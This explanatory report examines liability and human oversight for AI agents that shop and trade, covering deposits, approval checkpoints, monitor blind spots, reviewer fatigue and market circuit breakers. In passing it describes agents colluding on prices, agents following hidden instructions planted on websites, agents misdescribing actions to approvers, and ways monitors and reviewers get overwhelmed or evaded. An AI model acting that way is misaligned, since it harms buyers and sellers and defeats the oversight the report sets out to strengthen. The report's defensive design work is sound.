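This assumes that someone can always prove the cheating. If customers can prove it only half the time, the deposit has to be about $39. *Intelligent AI Delegation* outlines a procedure for deciding such cases. Whoever accepts a task puts up a deposit before starting. The customer can challenge the result within a set time by posting a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

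That could work well between companies, but it would be hard on individuals. Tom would have to put down a deposit before he could fix a washing machine, and Ruth would need spare cash to complain about a bad repair. To keep people like them, a market could waive deposits for individuals doing small jobs and let customers challenge small transactions for free. It would need another way to discourage frivolous complaints, such as a limit on how many each person can make.

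Deposits also tie up honest traders' money. If holding a $20 deposit costs $2 a period, the total cost of holding it for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9, is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = $20. An honest agent's owner would therefore pay as much over time as a cheat would lose at once by forfeiting the deposit. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the deposit grows with the agent's business, so a cheat that starts again on a small scale avoids most of the holding cost. With the same discount factor, once that cost exceeds 10% of the deposit per period, larger deposits make the temptation to cheat grow faster as an agent's reputation grows. Paying interest on deposits would reduce this problem. Deposits are a useful addition when the money at risk is easy to measure and cheating is easy to prove, but they are a poor substitute for knowing who owns the agent.

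### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Most mistakes won't involve cheating. Priya's agent bought her running shoes in size 9 instead of size 8, and the store refused to take them back. Several parties could bear the $96 loss. In this table, the deployer is the company that runs the agent for her, and the developer is the company that made the model.

| Party | Why it might pay | What it might reply |
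|---|---|---|
| Priya, the user | She approved the purchase | The screen didn't show the size |
| The deployer | Its agent guessed the size | The agent kept to the mandate |
| The developer | Its model made a poor guess | The deployer chose how to use the model |
| The store | It sold the shoes without returns | It delivered exactly what the agent ordered |
| The payment network or bank | It carried out the payment | The payment was properly authorised |

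American law protects consumers well against unauthorised payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says consumers typically bear no more than $50 of the loss on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. But Priya's payment was probably authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials authorised its payments, even those the consumer never intended. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

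Consumers may have other remedies. Goodwin notes that credit card law separately lets them dispute purchases of goods. Regulation E also requires banks to deal with "incorrect" transfers, and the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unintentionally end up covering agents' mistakes.

Contract law could also help. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), section 10(2) lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that companies can't override this rule in their terms of service. Priya's approval screen left out the size, so a court would have to decide whether it gave her a real chance to catch the mistake. The law dates from 1999, when the typical error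 was a shopper typing 100 instead of 10 on a company's website. How it applies to a mistake by the shopper's own agent is unsettled.

Card disputes don't fit Priya's case any better. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that existing mechanisms may offer a remedy but don't clearly settle who bears the loss when an agent makes an authorised purchase that its user didn't want. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, largely avoids the issue by asking the user to approve every purchase. Banks may also lack the information to settle a dispute, because they may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework designed for autonomous agents.

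Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. In Priya's case, the deployer could have added the size to the approval screen at almost no cost, so it should pay. If she had typed "size 9" herself, she should bear the loss. The rule is less clear when several companies could each have made a small improvement, but it gives each of them a reason to do so. Wagman doubts that the industry will settle the matter alone, because each company would like another to bear the loss.

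For longer chains, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes passing liability along the contracts. Each party is liable to whoever hired it for all the work it took on, including work it subcontracted, and then recovers what it can from its subcontractors. A similar rule would suit Tom, because he would bill the company whose agent hired him, and that company would have to find out who supplied the wrong address. The rule works only if each company can pay what it owes.

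### Treating a group of agents as one entity

Sometimes no single agent is clearly at fault. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of purchasing agents that agree with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Each agent had instructions to find a low price, but perhaps no one told them to collude.

One proposal is to treat a group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company whose employees each contributed to a harm. The group would have a registered name, a legal representative, and a fund or insurance policy to pay claims. A supplier could then claim against the group without identifying which agent had suggested the price limit.

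The idea suits stable groups, such as the agents that regularly arrange a retailer's installations. It is harder to apply to agents that work together for ten minutes and then separate. Someone would have to decide which agents had belonged to the group, and a firm might have to pay for a plan that its agent barely took part in. Owners could also shield themselves from claims by setting up groups with almost no money. To prevent this, owners would have to remain liable for anything the group couldn't pay. In the price-fixing example, the buyers are already companies that a court can hold responsible, so the group would mainly add a fund that pays the suppliers sooner.

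### Objections to identifying agents

Identifying agents can make it easier to track their owners. If Ruth's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, stores can combine their records of what she buys. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, from the web standards body W3C, reports that W3C's architecture group sees great potential for harm in bringing government-issued credentials to the web. As with proof of personhood, a partial remedy is to give each store a different identifier and have the issuer reveal the owner only in a dispute. The issuer would still have a record linking Ruth to her agent, which a hacker or a government might obtain. For very small prepaid purchases, such as a two-cent data lookup, it would be simpler not to identify anyone.

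A different complaint from small developers is that audits, paperwork and deposits may cost a student with one agent nearly as much as they cost a large company. The usual answer is to require more as the risk increases. ERC-8004 takes this approach to trust, with lighter checks for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis. A student could perhaps run an agent with a $50 spending limit after proving only who owns it. As with transaction caps, the limit would have to apply to the owner, not to each agent.

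Whoever runs a registry also gains power over the market. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that deciding what the software may do is becoming the most valuable role in business payments. A card network that ran a registry could refuse to list a rival's agent, much as Amazon keeps Muse out of its store.

Open registries remove that gatekeeper but don't spread control evenly. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion forum objected that a single shared registry would force every agent to use the same method of finding and identifying others.

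Several competing issuers could use a common credential format, give reasons when they refuse an agent and allow appeals. But a company that one issuer expelled for fraud could go to another, as the cheat in the worked example did. The issuers could prevent this by sharing a list of expelled owners, but that list would itself be a tool of surveillance and exclusion. If the list covered only proven fraud, and its entries expired and could be appealed, a few cheats could return, but it would do less harm to everyone else.

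## Asking a person before an agent acts

Even when the right company pays for a mistake, Priya still has shoes that don't fit and Tom has still driven across town for nothing. A checkpoint, where an agent waits for a person's decision before acting, could prevent some of these mistakes. It also gives people a working role as overseers. But people have little attention to spare, and agents can use it up quickly.

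### Four ways to involve a person

- **Approval of each action.** The agent asks before everything it does, as ChatGPT Wallet does for purchases.
- **Approval above a threshold.** The agent asks only about larger or riskier actions, such as purchases over $100.
- **Limits set in advance.** A person chooses a budget, a list of sellers or an end date, and the agent acts freely within them. An open mandate in Google's AP2 works this way.
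- **Review afterwards.** The agent acts, and a person later checks some or all of what it did, as people do with a card statement.

Limits on an agent's actions create a checkpoint only if software sends the actions that exceed them to a person, which is called escalation. Reviewing actions afterwards can't prevent a bad purchase, but it can catch one while the store still accepts returns. A sensible system would combine several of these methods.

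A checkpoint mainly protects the people who are consulted. Before the retailer's scheduling agent stops offering jobs to Tom, it may need approval from an analyst at the retailer, but nobody asks Tom.

### Deciding which purchases need a person

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a pattern they call an Approval Gate. Software blocks the actions that its rules forbid, lets through the ones they allow, and sends everything else to a person. The rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Confidence is worth adding, because a cheap and ordinary order may rest on a guess. For household shopping, a rule with invented thresholds might be:

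1. Refuse anything the principal has forbidden.
2. Ask if the purchase costs more than $200.
3. Ask if the purchase is irreversible and costs more than $20.
4. Ask if the agent had to guess an important term, such as a size or a date.
5. Otherwise go ahead, and list the purchase in a weekly summary.

Here is what the rule does with three purchases, assuming that Ruth's retailer accepts returns.

| Purchase | Reversible? | Cost | Guessed terms | Result |
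|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's reliability record | No | $0.02 | None | The agent buys it |
| Ruth's washing machine | Yes | $540 | None | The agent asks because of the price |
| Priya's running shoes | No | $96 | Size | The agent asks and shows the size |

With a $100 threshold alone, the agent would have bought Priya's shoes without asking her. A rule based only on whether a purchase is irreversible would have made the agent ask Ruth about spending two cents. Ruth may still find the question about the washing machine unnecessary, since she asked for one under $600. She could let a limit she sets for a particular purchase replace the general $200 threshold.

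An agent's stated confidence is weak evidence that it can safely act without asking a person, because an agent misled by a hidden instruction may still report complete confidence. Ordinary software can check for better signs that a person should be asked, such as a term that matches nothing in the principal's request or a seller the principal has never used.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, also considers how urgent an action is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an opponent may be interfering. Urgency can justify acting without asking a person first. If a thief is using Ruth's card, her agent should freeze it at once and tell her afterwards, since she can easily unfreeze it.

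The rule above judges each purchase separately, so an agent could make fifty non-refundable purchases at $19 each, spending $950 in total, without asking a person. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend a second pattern, Blast Radius Control, for actions that are safe on their own but harmful together. It puts several layers of limits on the agent, including caps on its total budget and on how often it can make requests.

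### A confirmation that bypasses the agent

A person's approval means little if the agent misdescribes what it is about to do. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a protocol that gets the details from the seller instead of the agent. In the paper's example, a traveller discusses business class and economy with an agent at length, then tells it to go ahead and book. The traveller wants economy, but the agent chooses business class.

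1. The agent sends the booking to the airline.
2. The airline recognises that the request comes from an agent. Its rules require a person to confirm any agent's booking over $100, so it holds the booking and replies with three web addresses: one for a confirmation service, one for the booking's details and one for the eventual result.
3. The agent passes these to the traveller's app, which opens the confirmation service in a browser. The traveller logs in.
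4. The service fetches the details directly from the airline, which has signed them. The traveller sees the flight, the date, the price of $1,200 and a short explanation in ordinary language.
5. If the traveller accepts, the service adds its own signature and returns the document to the airline, which makes the booking. If the traveller refuses, the airline cancels it.
6. The agent, which has been checking the third address, learns the result.

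The language model isn't involved in the confirmation, so it can't change what the traveller sees or fake the traveller's consent. The same method can keep private data from the agent. For a bank transfer, the bank can collect the account numbers on its own page and tell the agent only that the transfer went through.

The traveller still depends on the seller to show the right details. The draft's sample document lists the flight number, date and price but leaves out the cabin class, which the agent got wrong. The traveller would have to work out the mistake from the price, much as Priya would have had to notice her shoe size in a product code. The confirmation service also makes the final signature, so anyone relying on that signature has to trust that the service logged in the right person.

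### When nobody answers

CHEQ doesn't specify what happens if the traveller never responds, but two other designs do. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) puts each agent under controlling software that the agent can't override. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) places similar software between an agent and its principal's cryptocurrency wallet.

| | CHEQ | HEM | AESP |
|---|---|---|---|
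| Who sets the rules for asking | The seller or the user | The organisation running the agent, with some fixed rules | The principal |
| What the person sees | The action, its details and the price | The agent's goal, its confidence and the action it wants to take | The action and the rule it broke |
| Who signs | The seller and the confirmation service | The controlling software signs the request, and the person signs the answer | The person signs the answer |
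| If nobody answers | Not specified | Usually passes to the next person, and finally suspends or ends the work | The request expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't go ahead |
| Standing | Expired draft | Current draft | Preprint with working software |

None of the three is an established standard. CHEQ and HEM are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expire after six months unless revised. CHEQ expired on 22 April 2026, before its detailed specification was written. The current version of HEM dates from 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Sato wrote HEM alone, and Wang wrote AESP alone. Wang has published AESP's software but has left the results of its security and speed tests for a later report.

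Under HEM, an agent waiting for a person's decision may read information and plan, but it can't change anything. The person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent, end the work or ask once for more time. Operators can let some actions go ahead automatically when time runs out, but never those they have classed as high-value.

The person's signature in HEM covers a case number and the decision, but not the action. To prove that Ruth approved the purchase of this washing machine, an investigator has to check her signature together with the signed request that has the same case number. Otherwise someone could present her approval of a $5 purchase as approval of a $540 one.

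Treating silence as refusal is usually the safest default. If the agent treated silence as consent, the checkpoint would only notify the person. But if Ruth is on a plane when her agent asks about the washing machine, the offer may lapse and she may have to wait until the following week. The agent could instead take a step she can undo, such as reserving the machine for a day, or buy it with a clearance period in which she can cancel.

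### How few cases people can review

Suppose a market handles N transactions a day. It employs R reviewers, who each spend h hours a day on cases that take m minutes. One reviewer can finish 60h/m cases, so the team can finish 60Rh/m. The share of transactions they can review is therefore at most

60Rh / (mN).

Twenty reviewers who each work five hours a day and take six minutes per case can review 1,000 transactions a day. If agents make a million transactions a day, that is 0.1% of them, and reviewing them all would take 20,000 people. At ten million a day, the same twenty reviewers would cover 0.01%. Faster reviews would raise the share but give people less time to notice a problem.

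The same formula applies to a household. If Ruth spends ten minutes a day on approvals and each takes thirty seconds, she can consider 20 purchases a day. That is enough if her agent only buys groceries, but far too few if it also makes hundreds of paid lookups. Still, asking each principal spreads the work more widely than a central team can, because each new customer adds some time for reviewing transactions as well as more transactions to review.

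A central team has to choose its cases well. Suppose 100 of the million daily transactions are harmful. A random daily sample of 1,000 would include one of them about once every ten days. An automatic monitor could find 90 of the 100, but if it flagged 1% of the harmless transactions, the team would face about 10,000 false alarms a day. To stay within the team's 1,000 cases a day, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of harmless transactions.

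### Three tiers of oversight

For markets that move too fast for people to supervise directly, Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers:

- Automatic monitors watch the market continuously, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger.
- Automatic adjudicators examine flagged cases. They can put a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather the records.
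- Human experts decide the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

For example, 300 shoppers' agents might start buying gift cards from the same new store within a minute. A monitor flags the burst, and an adjudicator holds the payments and collects the agents' messages. An analyst then finds a hidden instruction on the store's website and cancels the orders. Without tamper-proof records and standard audit trails, which the researchers also call for, the analyst would need much longer than six minutes.

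Temporary holds can also do harm. If an adjudicator mistakes a busy day at Leila's repair shop for fraud and freezes her account, she may be unable to pay a supplier. Holds should therefore expire quickly unless a person renews them, and Leila should be able to reach that person.

The greatest weakness is that a case the monitor misses may never reach a person. Ghanem gives a formula for this problem, which is easy to adapt to shopping. For any purchase, let b be the chance that the agent makes a mistake and t the chance that the monitor would miss it. The share of all purchases with an uncaught mistake is

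E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E means the average over all purchases. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when purchases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the monitor.

Suppose 90% of purchases are easy, with both chances at 5%, and the other 10% are hard, with both at 55%. The average chance of a mistake is then 10%, and so is the average chance of missing one. If the two were unrelated, 1% of purchases would have an uncaught mistake. But most of the agent's mistakes fall on the hard purchases, where the monitor is also weakest, so the true share is

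0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%.

An agent and a monitor built on the same model are likely to make mistakes on the same purchases. Ghanem cites research finding that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Using different models helps, as does ordinary code that checks prices and limits. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Analysts should therefore look at the evidence first.

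Complaints from the people affected take reviewers time to read, but they can reveal problems that no monitor would flag and that the designers never thought to look for. For example, a worker knows that he has stopped getting jobs, even if every transaction looks normal.

### What people do when software keeps asking

The best evidence on approvals comes from programming. Until recently, Claude Code, a coding agent, asked by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

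In an experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 (89%).

The automatic check missed only six commands that the testers caught. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. In this experiment, asking a person about every command would have added almost no protection beyond the check.

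Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it wants its agents to run longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. The comparison also doesn't show how many safe commands the check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Shoppers may do better than the testers because a price is easier to judge than a computer command, but Ruth may still read her fiftieth request less carefully than her first.

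More encouragingly, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. These rejections may reflect differences in taste rather than dangers avoided, but they do suggest that people engage with a question when their answer can change the result. A shopping agent could ask Ruth once to approve a plan, such as choosing among three retailers and buying only items she can return, instead of asking about each step.

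HEM is meant to detect tired reviewers. Its software scores each person from 0 to 1, based on signs such as faster decisions, long runs of identical answers and hours worked. If the score falls below 0.40 and another warning sign appears, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the person can't approve anything for 30 minutes. In Sato's hypothetical example, a manager's time per decision drops from 45 seconds to under three after about forty approvals. Anthropic's article gives no decision times for its testers.

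An attacker could abuse this rule by sending trivial requests until the reviewer has to rest. HEM therefore requires a second person to take over. It also replaces the rest with a security alert if more than 40% of the tiring requests came from one agent's session in the last 15 minutes. But this exception would probably apply to Sato's own example, in which a single purchasing agent sends all the requests, so the manager would keep approving them while tired. Limiting how many requests one agent can send would address the cause more directly.

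### Habit or justified trust?

People may approve more of an agent's requests over time because they have stopped checking them, or because they have good reason to trust the agent. Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that people approve out of habit. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later commands were no safer, so the testers had no good reason to refuse fewer of them. The testers who got through the most requests may also have been less careful from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

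An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, is harder to interpret. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's own account, attributes the gradual rise to growing trust. It adds that part of the rise may come from users changing the default setting to give Claude more independence as they became familiar with it.

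Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that these users step in when something seems unusual. This is consistent with justified trust, where people approve fewer small steps and watch for real problems. But experienced users also give the agent harder tasks, which may need more interruptions, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

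To tell the two explanations apart, a company could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse. If trust is justified, experienced users should still catch most of the test requests they see, and should approve more actions from reliable agents than from unreliable ones. If they are approving out of habit, they will approve almost everything from both. This test wouldn't cover users who have turned approvals off, so the company would have to measure whether those users notice mistakes in time to interrupt or reverse them.

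### Do limits set in advance keep people in control?

One answer to all these problems is for people to set limits calmly in advance instead of approving individual actions. Software can then apply those limits to every transaction at full speed. Wang's version of this idea is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign".

AESP checks each payment's size, time of day, recipient, blockchain and payment method. It also checks whether the agent has paid under these rules before, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. It sets money aside as it approves each payment, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the last $50. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or a similar biometric check. These controls work only if the agent has no other way to reach the wallet's keys.

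Such limits do preserve some control. They apply to every transaction, however many there are, and software doesn't get tired.

They are weaker when harm results from a series of permitted actions. Wang's sample rules allow payments of up to 100 units each and 500 a day, starting at nine in the morning. A compromised agent could spend the whole day's budget within seconds of nine o'clock without breaking a rule. Wang acknowledges this gap. A limit on payments per hour would give the principal time to notice and freeze the agent.

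People also tend to set limits too loosely. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. AESP has a similar weakness. If an agent has several sets of rules, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so the loosest set is the effective limit. Principals may add a generous exception for one purchase and forget about it, so exceptions should expire automatically.

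The hardest cases are the ones nobody foresaw. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that agents can act in ways their deployers neither intended nor could have predicted. They conclude that a responsible organisation has to limit an agent's authority and be able to revoke it. That is sensible, but limits can control only what the people setting them thought to measure.

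Suppose Leila lets her agent buy spare parts from three suppliers, up to $200 an order and $1,000 a day. A manufacturer announces that one of its pumps can overheat and catch fire. One of the suppliers hasn't seen the warning and halves the pump's price to clear its stock, and the agent places five orders for $200 each. Every order passes every check, so the agent has no reason to ask Leila, who would have refused. The budget limits her spending, but not the damage if she fits a pump in a customer's kitchen and it catches fire.

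She could add a rule that sends unusually low prices to her for approval. The rule would catch this case, but it would also flag many ordinary sales, and the next surprise may not involve price. A monitor that flags anything unusual would catch more surprises, but it would also raise more false alarms and might miss the same things the agent misses.

Reviewing orders afterwards is useful here because Leila doesn't have to predict the problem. If she sees five orders for the same pump in that evening's summary, she may look up the pump and return all five before she fits any. But when the first mistake could injure someone or cause an irreversible loss, a person needs to decide before the agent acts, even if that slows the purchase.

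## Slowing agent markets to a speed people can follow

Asking a person to approve a purchase slows that purchase but does little about problems caused by thousands of purchases at once. Suppose households' agents shop for energy, one of the markets that Reid and colleagues consider. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it within moments. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents leave for the next-cheapest supplier, which does the same. Each switch would look sensible to a household asked to approve it.

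Five measures act on the market as a whole.

| Measure | What triggers it | What stops | Who restarts it | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A measure of risk crosses a threshold | Some or all trading | A clock or an investigator | Overseers |
| Rate limit | An agent sends too many requests | That agent's requests | Software, when the next period begins | Direct buyers and sellers |
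| Charge per interaction | Every message or offer | Nothing, but heavy use becomes expensive | Nobody needs to | Direct buyers and sellers |
| Batch trading | The clock | Matching, until the batch closes | Software, at the closing time | Direct sellers and hired workers |
| Clearance period | A new deal, perhaps above a set size | Delivery and final payment | A clock, unless the principal cancels | Principals |

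The best evidence comes from share markets, where software has traded faster than people can follow for about two decades.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

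| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 pm | An investment fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 pm | The price has fallen 5.1%, and under 1% of the morning's buy orders remain. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 3:08 pm | The price is nearly back where it started |

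The fund had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program could sell faster just as buyers were disappearing. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could.

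CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in that account, but the timing supports it. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the price recovered while the program was still selling.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out what is happening. The pause restored order but gave ordinary investors no better chance to take part. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

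The pause also covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the regulators' preliminary findings included the hypothesis that one exchange slowing down by itself had made matters worse.

Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, in 286 securities, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 60% cut-off was only roughly fair, since someone who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $17 did not.

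### What later halts changed

Regulators began with a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In April 2011, the exchanges proposed replacing it with what an SEC notice calls a "limit up-limit down" mechanism. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes and the permitted band is 5%, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. Trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* adds that every other market must observe the pause, so no exchange slows down alone. The share's main exchange can extend the pause by five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

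Market-wide halts already existed in 2010, but the first took effect only after a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell about 9%. Under revised rules that the SEC scheduled for 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, which is long enough for a person to read the news and decide whether to sell. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

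These halts don't prevent falls that have a real cause. American exchanges halted all stock trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of those days the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt. In July 2026, the Korean exchange halted trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8%. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributes the selling to doubts about technology companies' spending on AI. Those doubts may have been justified, in which case the halt only gave other investors time to reach the same conclusion.

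A badly designed halt can spread panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell quickly. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably caused much of the harm.

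Halting trading in many assets separately can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders then struggled to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

### Circuit breakers for agent markets

Regulators expect AI to make such episodes more likely. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that they could collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*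 (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that the Bank is exploring "kill switches". Switching off a firm's agent in a falling market would stop it from selling, but would also remove any offers it had made to buy.

For agent markets more generally, Tomašev and colleagues propose triggers such as unstable prices, a sudden rise in how often agents trade, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of some resource. The response would come in stages. In the energy market, with invented figures, it might work like this:

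- **1,000 switches a minute, five times the usual number:** the market charges agents more for each switch.
- **5,000 a minute:** no household's agent may switch more than once a day.
- **20,000 a minute:** the market stops all switches except for homes that would otherwise have no supply.

After a halt in share trading, the market reopens once a set time has passed. Tomašev and colleagues would instead reopen an agent market only after someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That gives overseers more power, since trading can't resume until they understand what went wrong. It could also stop honest sellers from trading for days, because an operator who fears blame has a strong reason to wait. A reasonable compromise would end each halt after two hours unless a named official renewed it and published the reason.

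Reid and colleagues want to hide the thresholds from agents to prevent gaming. An agent that knew the market would stop at 20,000 switches might rush to act before the limit, as Chinese investors may have done. But Leila can't plan for or challenge a rule she knows nothing about. The operator could publish what it measures and what happens at each stage, and keep only the exact numbers secret.

### Charges and limits on messages

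Sending a message costs an agent almost nothing, so it can make thousands of offers to wear down the other side or test a seller's software for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a very small tax on each interaction, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. They also suggest charging agents that pollute shared data. The fee would be high for adding records 95% identical to existing ones and low for adding something new and verifiable.

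Suppose a market charges a tenth of a cent per message. If Ruth's agent sends 40 messages to buy her washing machine, she pays four cents. A firm that sends two million pays $2,000. Leila would hardly notice the charge on her own replies, and she might get far fewer pointless questions. But the charge would add 10% to the price of a two-cent data lookup that takes two messages.

Kirilenko and colleagues oppose taxes, limits and fees as remedies for flash crashes, preferring short pauses followed by an auction to reopen trading. They argue that fast traders would pass on the cost of such measures, mostly to the least technically skilled investors. This argument is weaker for a market in repairs, where a person sends few messages and may trade without a fast intermediary. A free daily message allowance would further protect small users, provided each owner got only one, however many agents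 they ran.

A rate limit works better than a charge when the market has a fixed capacity to protect, because a rich firm can pay the charge and carry on. If Leila can answer 12 questions an hour, a cap of two per buyer protects her time better than a charge that a large buyer would ignore.

### Why some economists would trade in batches

Most stock exchanges process orders continuously, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100, and news arrives that makes it worth $101. The first trader to reach the exchange gains a dollar at the dealer's expense, and a trader who arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing. The dealer has to charge everyone slightly more to cover such losses.

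Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how traders compete to exploit price gaps between the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together over minutes but are almost unrelated over a thousandth of a second, so a trader who sees one move first can profit from the other. As competition made traders faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built $300 million project as an example of what firms spend on speed. Romero also reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and helps investors find someone to trade with.

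Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction about every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders, ignores which arrived first and sets one price for everybody. Suppose three people each want to buy one share, for at most $103, $101 and $99, and three want to sell one, for at least $98, $100 and $102. Two of the buyers and two of the sellers would accept $100.50, so all four trade at that price.

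If news makes the dealer's $100 share worth $101, the traders who saw the news now have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $101. The dealer gets most of the extra dollar, and traders gain nothing by being a millionth of a second faster. In a letter to American regulators, Budish and colleagues add that batches should attract more standing orders, which would make small flash crashes less likely.

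Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured these races in the shares of large British companies, using exchange data that included failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute in each share. The races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, yet they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. This is stronger evidence that the races raise investors' costs than that batching orders would lower them, because the exchange was not running batches.

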